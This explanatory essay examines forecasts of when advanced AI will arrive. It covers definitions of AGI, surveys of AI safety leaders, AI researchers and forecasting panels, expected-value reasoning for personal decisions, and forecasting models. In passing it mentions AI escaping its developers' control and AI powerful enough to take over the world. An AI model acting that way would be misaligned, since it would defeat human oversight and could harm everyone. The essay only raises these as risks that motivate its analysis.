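# When researchers worried about AI risk expect advanced AI, and whether that justifies changing one's life

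## What a timeline is and what counts as a large commitment

If advanced AI may come within years, should a person change career, leave a degree, stop saving for retirement or put off having children? Many people who work on the risks of AI expect machines that can do almost all human work within about a decade. In one group of AI safety leaders, half gave 2033 or earlier as the year by which such machines are as likely as not to exist. Some people have already rearranged their lives around dates like that. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, which considers such AI likely within a decade, begins its list of advice with a trip to Italy. A contributor to the online thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* wrote that, from a purely selfish point of view, someone who expects world-changing AI in 20 years should probably handle money, relationships and health a little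 differently from someone who expects none in their lifetime.

In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. In conversation, people name one year instead of a distribution, and often don't say which level of AI they mean.

### Arrival of what?

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all human work, or nearly all desk work, and it matters a lot which of the two is meant. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions of AGI and related terms in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. They use AGI to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, and concede that "most" leaves open which tasks qualify.

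Other forecasters define advanced AI more exactly, and in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI could pass this test even if no machine could do physical work such as fitting a boiler. The institute also asked its panel for the year in which more than half the panelists would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

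*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, sets a much lower bar: an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. The writer points out that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, and judges that the newest models "almost" meet the bar.

Under a loose enough definition, AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) found researchers on both sides. Two of them set such different standards that they could agree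 on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, wants a system that learns far more from far less reading.

Surveys of AI researchers use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say that it exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than any definition of AGI above because it covers every task, including physical work. They exclude only tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. They also asked about the *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do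 every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In principle the two are nearly equivalent, since occupations consist of tasks.

Even the term HLMI is not always used the same way. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person, which is a far easier standard to meet than the one in Grace's survey. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attribute the older definition to Grace's survey when they discuss its results.

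*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects on the world. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold speed-up of economic growth. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses a lower threshold: AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. The reason for choosing this threshold is that existing plans stop working as intended roughly after AI reaches it, so someone choosing a career would most like to know when that will happen.

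### Possible, in use, or held back

Two people who define AGI the same way can still mean different things by the date it arrives. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the year a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), the year businesses put it into ordinary products, and the year it visibly affects productivity, jobs or national security. In their example, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

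The length of the gaps is uncertain. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and very capable AI might help to deploy itself. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so their dates refer to the early end of this sequence.

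Which date matters for a personal decision depends on the decision. A student who wonders whether a profession will still be hiring in 2032 needs a date for widespread use. Someone who wants to help prevent an AI from escaping its developers' control needs the earlier date, when the system first exists in a laboratory, because the danger can begin before any customer has it.

A timeline also depends on whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts, among other things, when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its August 2026 update, the group said its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. It admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supplementary material had implied an allowance for slowdowns, while some of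 its forecasters were assuming there would be none.

By late 2026 that assumption had become a substantial one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. The paper defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a set level of capability are created. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). However, the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

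ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes rules that slow the growth of capability, by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research, from rules that delay only the release of finished models, by making companies hold them back for testing. The second kind would push back the date that matters to the student but leave the laboratory date about where it was.

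A reader who borrows a full-speed forecast therefore has to adjust it for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2031, and the reader sees a one-in-three chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent that. The reader's own probability is then two-thirds of 50%, or about 33%.

### Reading a distribution

Take an invented forecaster, whose numbers come from no survey or model. For one fixed definition of AGI, she gives these chances that it will have arrived by the end of each year:

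| By the end of | Chance it has arrived | Chance added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | 25% | 15% |
| 2037 | 50% | 25% |
| 2060 | 75% | 25% |
| 2100 | 85% | 10% |
| After 2100, or never | – | 15% |

Her *median year* is 2037, the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI. The other rows are percentiles too, with 2031 as her 25th-percentile year and 2060 as her 75th. If asked for a date, she would probably say that she expects AGI in 2037. A listener would take this to mean "some time around 2037", which describes her beliefs poorly, because she gives a 25% chance that AGI comes by 2031 and a 15% chance that it does not come this century.

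Her most likely individual years all fall well before her median of 2037. Her distribution adds about five percentage points a year between 2029 and 2031, about four between 2032 and 2037, and only about one from 2038 to 2060. She cannot give an average arrival year, because she gives some probability to "never". An 80% interval, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, would start in 2028 and end at some unstated point after 2100.

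Real forecasts typically have this lopsided shape, and Forethought argues that it makes any single number misleading. If a forecaster says "four years", almost everyone will understand something like three to five. Giving single numbers also leads people to argue when they don't actually disagree. One person says that AGI could be here in five years and another says that it will more likely take longer, but both claims are consistent with the invented forecaster's view.

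Her probabilities should also change as time passes, even if she learns only that AGI has not arrived. If it has not arrived by the end of 2031, she should drop the 25% she had placed on the years up to then and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. Her chance of arrival by 2037 then falls from 50% to 33%, her chance of no arrival this century rises from 15% to 20%, and her median moves to about 2048 (if the probability between 2037 and 2060 is spread evenly). These changes follow from the distribution she stated in 2026, so she would not be moving the goalposts. In practice she would learn much else in those five years, which could easily outweigh this effect.

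### Expected value

A decision depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities, since a small chance of a large loss can matter more than a large chance of a small one. The usual way to combine the two is to calculate the *expected value* by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose the forecaster must choose between a project that takes until the end of 2031 and is worth 100 units, and one that takes a year and is worth 60. Either project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before she finishes it, and she thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives within the year.

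- Long project: 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 0 = 75
- Short project: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 0 = 57

The long project is the better choice, despite a one-in-four chance of coming to nothing. Forethought applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. The essay puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation doesn't use a median year. It depends only on the chance that AI arrives before the project is finished, and two people whose medians are 15 years apart might agree on that chance.

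The method has limits that matter for large personal decisions. She will end up with either 100 or nothing, never 75. The sum is also only as reliable as the values that go into it, including the decision about whose welfare to count.

### Which commitments are large

When acting on an uncertain forecast, the size of a commitment depends on how much someone would lose by reversing it if the forecast turned out wrong. A commitment that takes years to bring benefits can still be easy to reverse. Forethought lists doctorates, major career changes and new organisations among the things that bring benefits only after several years, but a doctoral student can leave after one year and lose little more than that year.

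People can easily misjudge how hard a commitment is to reverse, because they can stop without undoing its effects. A 30-year-old who skips a year of pension contributions can start again the next year, but at a steady 5% return the missing money would have grown more than fivefold by the age of 65. A student on formal leave can usually go back, but one who has given up a scarce place may not get another. Someone who puts off having children for two years at 41 is more likely to lose the chance than someone who does so at 27.

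A person can revise a reversible step as their distribution changes, as the invented forecaster's would by 2031. An irreversible step has to be justified by today's probabilities, including the 15% on "not this century". This favours waiting only up to a point, because delay can be irreversible too. Forethought thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, and by then most of the useful responses will no longer be possible.

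People can also make the same commitment for their own benefit or for other people's. For example, one person may leave a degree to earn money while people still can, and another may leave to work on making AI safe.

| | For the person's own welfare | For other people's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to reverse** | Taking a long trip now; cutting pension contributions for a year | Trying AI safety work during a leave of absence |
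| **Harder to reverse** | Spending retirement savings; giving up a degree place to earn sooner | Giving savings away; resigning a secure post for AI safety work |

The two kinds of reason rest on different facts. A self-regarding choice depends on when AI arrives and what the person's life would be like afterwards, whether or not the person can influence either. Someone who expects to retire in 2060 and shares the invented forecast sees a 75% chance of AGI before retirement. That person still has a reason to save, because there is a 25% chance of reaching 2060 without AGI and needing the whole pension. Even if AGI arrives before then, savings could be worth a great deal or nothing.

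More has to be true to justify an altruistic career change. AI has to arrive late enough for the work to matter, there has to be a real chance that AI would go badly, and the person's own work has to change that chance. Someone can be confident of the first two and have almost no idea about the third. But any benefit would go to everyone alive and perhaps to later generations, so even a very small change in the odds could matter a lot.

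Decisions about having children fit the scheme least well. A couple may wait because they want to spend the next few years on other things, a reason that concerns themselves. They may also wait because they fear what a child would live through. That reason concerns someone else's welfare, but it depends on when advanced AI arrives and how it goes, not on whether the parents can change either.

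## What surveys find: AI safety leaders, AI researchers and forecasters

AI safety leaders' median year of 2033 comes from a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future). Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences have answered similar questions, as has a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Both groups are larger, and both expect AGI later than the safety leaders do, by more than 60 years on one version of the question.

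### AI safety leaders

The summit's organisers collected the answers in February 2026, and 59 attendees agreed to share theirs publicly. They defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. The organisers asked about feasibility, not adoption.

The median respondent gave 2033 as the year with a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. 22% of respondents gave 2030 or earlier, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. 48 respondents also answered an optional question about the year with a 25% chance, and their median answer was 2030.

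The range "2031 to 2036" is the spread of 59 leaders' middle guesses, and each leader may be far less sure than that range suggests. The organisers did not ask for the year with a 75% or 90% chance, so the answers don't show where the later half of anyone's probability lies, and it could lie very late. In January 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose dates are among the earliest in the field, had an 80% interval for superintelligence of 2027 to 2195.

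The definition covers builders, barbers and waiters, and several respondents said this made their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, and expected robots to be the limiting factor. Another thought that more than 10% of today's roles are manual or need a human-like body, in which case AI that did every desk job would still not meet the definition.

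When the organisers published the results online, readers argued about the guest list. One critic wrote that the organisers had chosen people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas common at Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford, two offices where many AI safety and effective altruist groups work. According to this critic, the organisers then told the guests to read memos by the cluster's central figures, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

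An organiser accepted that the meeting selects for concern about existential risk, since that was its subject, but doubted that the memos had much influence, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any (the organiser did not have full data on this). The disputed memos were about people using AI to seize power, so this part of the disagreement has little bearing on the dates. Another commenter asked whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics from each of several groups with different outlooks, including academic machine learning, the campaign Pause AI and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The commenter also worried that only a few of the people at such a large gathering were real leaders.

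The organiser's reply doesn't answer a simpler objection. People who think AGI is many decades away seldom make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and people who worry about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would not go to such a summit. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI by 2035, and that one in five of them goes into AI safety, compared with one in a hundred of the others. The field would then contain 20 people who expect AGI by 2035 and 9 who don't, a majority of 69%, even if nobody in it knew anything that the other researchers didn't.

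The leaders' agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 59 well-informed people chosen without regard to their views. The leaders could still be right. Some of them presumably joined the field because they had studied the evidence closely and concluded that time was short, and they have thought about the question far longer than most people.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, every author they could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and drew 738 answers. The respondents were working AI scientists in general, and only 7.6% of them said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive.

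The dates that reached the headlines combine many respondents' answers. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years, in the HLMI question) and estimated the chance of arrival within each. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The group's median year is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

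The 2023 curve for HLMI, which covers every task, reached a 10% probability in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060, and it had moved by only one year since 2016. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Another 774 respondents answered the question about the full automation of labour, which covers occupations instead of tasks. Their average forecast did not reach a 10% chance until 2037 or a 50% chance until 2116.

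AI Impacts ran its newest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that 2,052 of 19,874 invited researchers replied, about 10%, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them after dropping people it had invited by mistake. Both dates had moved closer again.

| Round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
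|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the researchers gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years, and in 2024 within 18 years, or by 2042. The latest answers are now two years old. If opinion has kept moving in the same direction, today's date would be earlier than 2042, but nobody has measured it.

The recent dates are less new than the trend suggests. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that in 2012 and 2013 the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The experts of 2024 gave a similar date, but for a much harder achievement, because Müller and Bostrom set a far lower bar for the term.

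#### Tasks and occupations

The two columns of the table can't both be right. Since jobs consist of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet in every round it has been more than 50 years later.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents also had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a job that is hard to automate probably makes full automation seem more distant, although the survey does not test this.

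Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for all occupations. This crude method ignores any acceleration and treats each area separately, but it suggests that the earlier date, from the task answers, fits better with what researchers see in their own work.

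#### Years and probabilities

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw answers from 2023. Among respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years away, in 2043. Among those asked for a probability, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years, or 2063. AI Impacts had assigned respondents to the two groups at random, so the wording alone produced the gap of about 20 years.

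Adamczewski also shows how much the results depend on the analyst's choices. Pooling the task and occupation answers, and taking the median of people's curves instead of the average, moves the 50% date to 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement and very low confidence that using the median was. Pooling does stop people from quoting only the more exciting date, and Adamczewski found that the task date had received far more coverage. But if one of the two answers must be badly wrong, blending them is not obviously better than using the more plausible one.

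The researchers disagree widely, whatever method an analyst chooses. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. A single date for "AI researchers" falls somewhere in the middle of that range and may match the views of few of them.

#### Who answered

Some readers worry about the survey's 15% response rate. One commented under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. In *FAQ*, a 2025 post on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of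 very advanced AI also gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else.

This is a good defence of the survey's risk figures, which were what the critics attacked. The dates need a separate check, and the limited evidence suggests they are somewhat too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others, and Grace found them only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. We can only guess whether these staff would have given earlier dates, but the leaders of their companies do so in public.

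### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists and people from industry. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the early rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. The superforecasters earned their name by accurately predicting geopolitical events, and many have stayed accurate for years. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about AGI, because it has not arrived under any demanding definition.

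Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it is that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, using its definition based on non-physical work. It also asked in what year that would happen, if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

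These years assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall estimated chance of AGI by 2039 is 25% times 80%, or 20%.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts reach only about 40% by 2050, so 2050 is not their median year in the ordinary sense. A straight line between the rows for 2050 and 2065 puts the overall 50% point at about 2057.

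These overall chances are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. In an invented example with three experts, Anna is 95% sure of AGI this century and, if it comes, gives a 60% chance that it comes by 2050. Ben's figures are 80% and 30%, and Carla's are 50% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 57%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying medians works much better if the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same expert then tends to be the median on both questions. That seems plausible for this panel, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

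In the same survey, the institute asked experts where AI will fall by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance they gave to AGI by 2039. The two figures can be reconciled, since one is an average and the other comes from medians, and AI might transform society without beating top professionals at every desk job. Still, the AGI forecast alone understates how much change the panel expects in the 2030s.

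The panel's expectations have risen as well. Among people who answered the impact question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Some of the panel's short-range forecasts had already proved too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

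The panel's next two surveys covered other subjects. The first, in May and June 2026, was about major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the second, which was about benefits.

#### The "rapid progress" result

People still quote one early finding of the panel in its original form, which should be treated with caution. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. That figure would put the panel not far from the safety leaders.

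But the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" or "slow" as the best description of events, not how likely rapid progress was. The blogger titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panelist might think that 90% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress were not. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, she should predict a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. A predicted share of 23% would mean that she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

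Nobody can run this calculation on the real answers. The question took up three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that many panelists simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted doing this. The institute has since corrected the report's wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

The institute asked the question this way so that it could score its panelists. People in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, but they will be able to count votes. One of the researchers also said that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal reasonably agreed that the mistake did not undermine the rest. But the question was one of only a handful about AI progress in general, and it is now close to useless as evidence of when the experts expect any given level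 of progress.

Another critic objected to the scenarios because even the "slow" one included household robots that load dishwashers and AI that handles about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and respondents had no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario could also cover slower progress, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

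The 2026 question about AGI is sounder because its answers are real probabilities, but it still combines a forecast about AI with one about what the panel will say about AI.

### How likely they think a disaster is

The summit's organisers also asked respondents to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the average 34%. The middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and 9 of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more.

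The 25% covers more than the chance that AI kills everyone, because the question did not specify a cause and respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and said losing power might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. A third thought full extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and mostly had in mind nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

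AI researchers are less worried than the safety leaders, but more worried than they used to be. In the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the median respondent gave a 10% chance, up from 5% in 2023, that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

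LEAP's experts considered a different event, a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes one by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. This definition includes disasters that humanity would survive and leaves out a takeover in which few people die, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the summit's 25%.

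Older surveys show just as wide a range. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, covered the danger from AI but not when advanced AI would arrive. A reader who compared its risk estimate with about 15 others found it was roughly the fourth highest. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study with much lower estimates, in which superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%.

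Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the same project, members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds and included examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, than when they asked for a percentage. Specialists may be less easily swayed, but Grace and colleagues do not rule out a similar effect among their own respondents.

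The summit's respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to think a catastrophe more likely, but the link was weak. The correlation between their AGI dates and their risk estimates was −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in the estimates. Most of LEAP's forecasters, whether gloomy or hopeful, agreed that faster progress is more dangerous in itself, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

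The leaders' dates made more difference to their views on what the field should do. Those with a median year of 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into addressing the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

### Why the dates differ

| Group and date of survey | What has to be possible | Year with a 50% chance |
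|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Automating over 90% of 2025 roles | 2033 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Automating every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Automating every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Beating top professionals at non-physical work, with most of the panel agreeing | About 2057 |

Differences in definition explain less of this than one might expect. HLMI is the strictest standard in the table, yet AI researchers put it about 15 years before LEAP's experts reach even odds on a standard that excludes physical work. LEAP's standard is tougher than the summit's in other respects, because the system must be on sale, beat top professionals and convince most of the panel. That might explain several years of the 24-year gap between the summit's 2033 and LEAP's 2057, but hardly all of it.

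Differences in wording don't fully explain the gap either. The summit's question was about automating more than 90% of roles, while the closely similar AI Impacts question was about all occupations, yet the answers are 65 years apart. Automating the last tenth of jobs could take a long time, and one commenter on the summit's results thought that replacing "all" with "90%" had made the answers much less scattered. Another replied that the main difference was in who had answered, which is more plausible. Half of the individual 2023 answers for full automation fell between about 2045 and some point after 2120, while the latest answer from any of the 59 safety leaders was 2045.

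The question's wording may still have made the summit's date somewhat earlier. The organisers asked for the year with a 50% chance, and among AI researchers that form of the question gives a waiting time about half as long as the one they give when asked for the chance by a given year. Wording probably has less effect on people who have thought about their timelines for years than on researchers considering the matter for the first time, but nobody has tried both forms on safety leaders.

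The choice of respondents may also affect the dates. The summit drew people who had already decided to devote their careers to AI risk. Volunteers for forecasting exercises also tend to give early dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who had signed up to predict AI progress in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, which probably makes its dates later. Economists know more than computer scientists about how slowly new technology has spread through past economies, but this helps more with predicting AI's effects on jobs than with predicting when a laboratory will first build advanced AI.

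The date of each survey also matters because opinion has been moving quickly. AI researchers brought their HLMI date forward by five years in the 14 months between the last two rounds. All the answers in the table predate the autumn of 2026. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who build forecasting models, said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a leading company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

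Even after allowing for all this, a real disagreement remains, much of it within the groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that about half of the variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts comes from differences between experts. People also seem to disagree more about the longer run than about the next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted 2025 about equally well. They could agree on how fast test scores would rise and still disagree about whether an AI with those scores would soon be able to do the rest of human work.

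## What forecasting models predict

Forecasting models estimate when AI could take over a given kind of work. A modeller picks a measure of AI's abilities, such as the length of task it can complete, projects it forward, and chooses the level at which AI could do that work. Data can guide the first two steps, but the level is largely a guess, so people who accept the same trend can still arrive at dates years apart.

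### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model that many people in the field relied on for the next few years. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, starts from the amount of computation needed to train a transformative AI. Nobody knew that amount, so she took several estimates from biology, ranging from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood (roughly 10^24 operations) to the computation all nervous systems performed over evolution (roughly 10^41). She weighted each estimate, then projected how fast computing prices would fall, algorithms would become more efficient and budgets would grow, to estimate when someone could afford the training run. Her median was about 2050.

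Cotra's estimates of the computation needed span 17 orders of magnitude, so the forecast date depends heavily on how she weights them. The method also assumes that researchers who can afford enough computation will know how to build advanced AI with it. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, and her more recent forecasts start from what AI systems can already do.

### Time horizons

The most popular measure of that kind is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a set success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, times people on programming tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and finds the length at which an AI's success rate drops to 50%. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's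 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was only 27 minutes.

METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its tasks, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that her prediction already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

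To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose which time horizon would count as full automation. The table starts from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and assumes steady doubling and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Horizon that would equal full automation | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 7 months | Date if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.1 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
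| One working year | 8.7 | Late 2030 | Autumn 2028 |
| Ten working years | 12.0 | Late 2032 | Late 2029 |

Nobody knows which row is right. A programmer who has spent a year on a project knows things about it that no newcomer could pick up in a day, which may be a reason to choose a long horizon. But companies split most year-long projects into pieces that take a week or two. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% also adds 3.4 doublings, or between 14 months and two years.

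Time horizons may also not keep doubling at a steady rate. An AI that could do everything a person can do, however long it took, would have an unlimited horizon. To reach that point, the doublings would have to speed up, and forecasters disagree about when that would start. The AI Futures Project, which at first built its own model on time horizons, now counts this problem among the method's "huge weaknesses" and doubts whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation.

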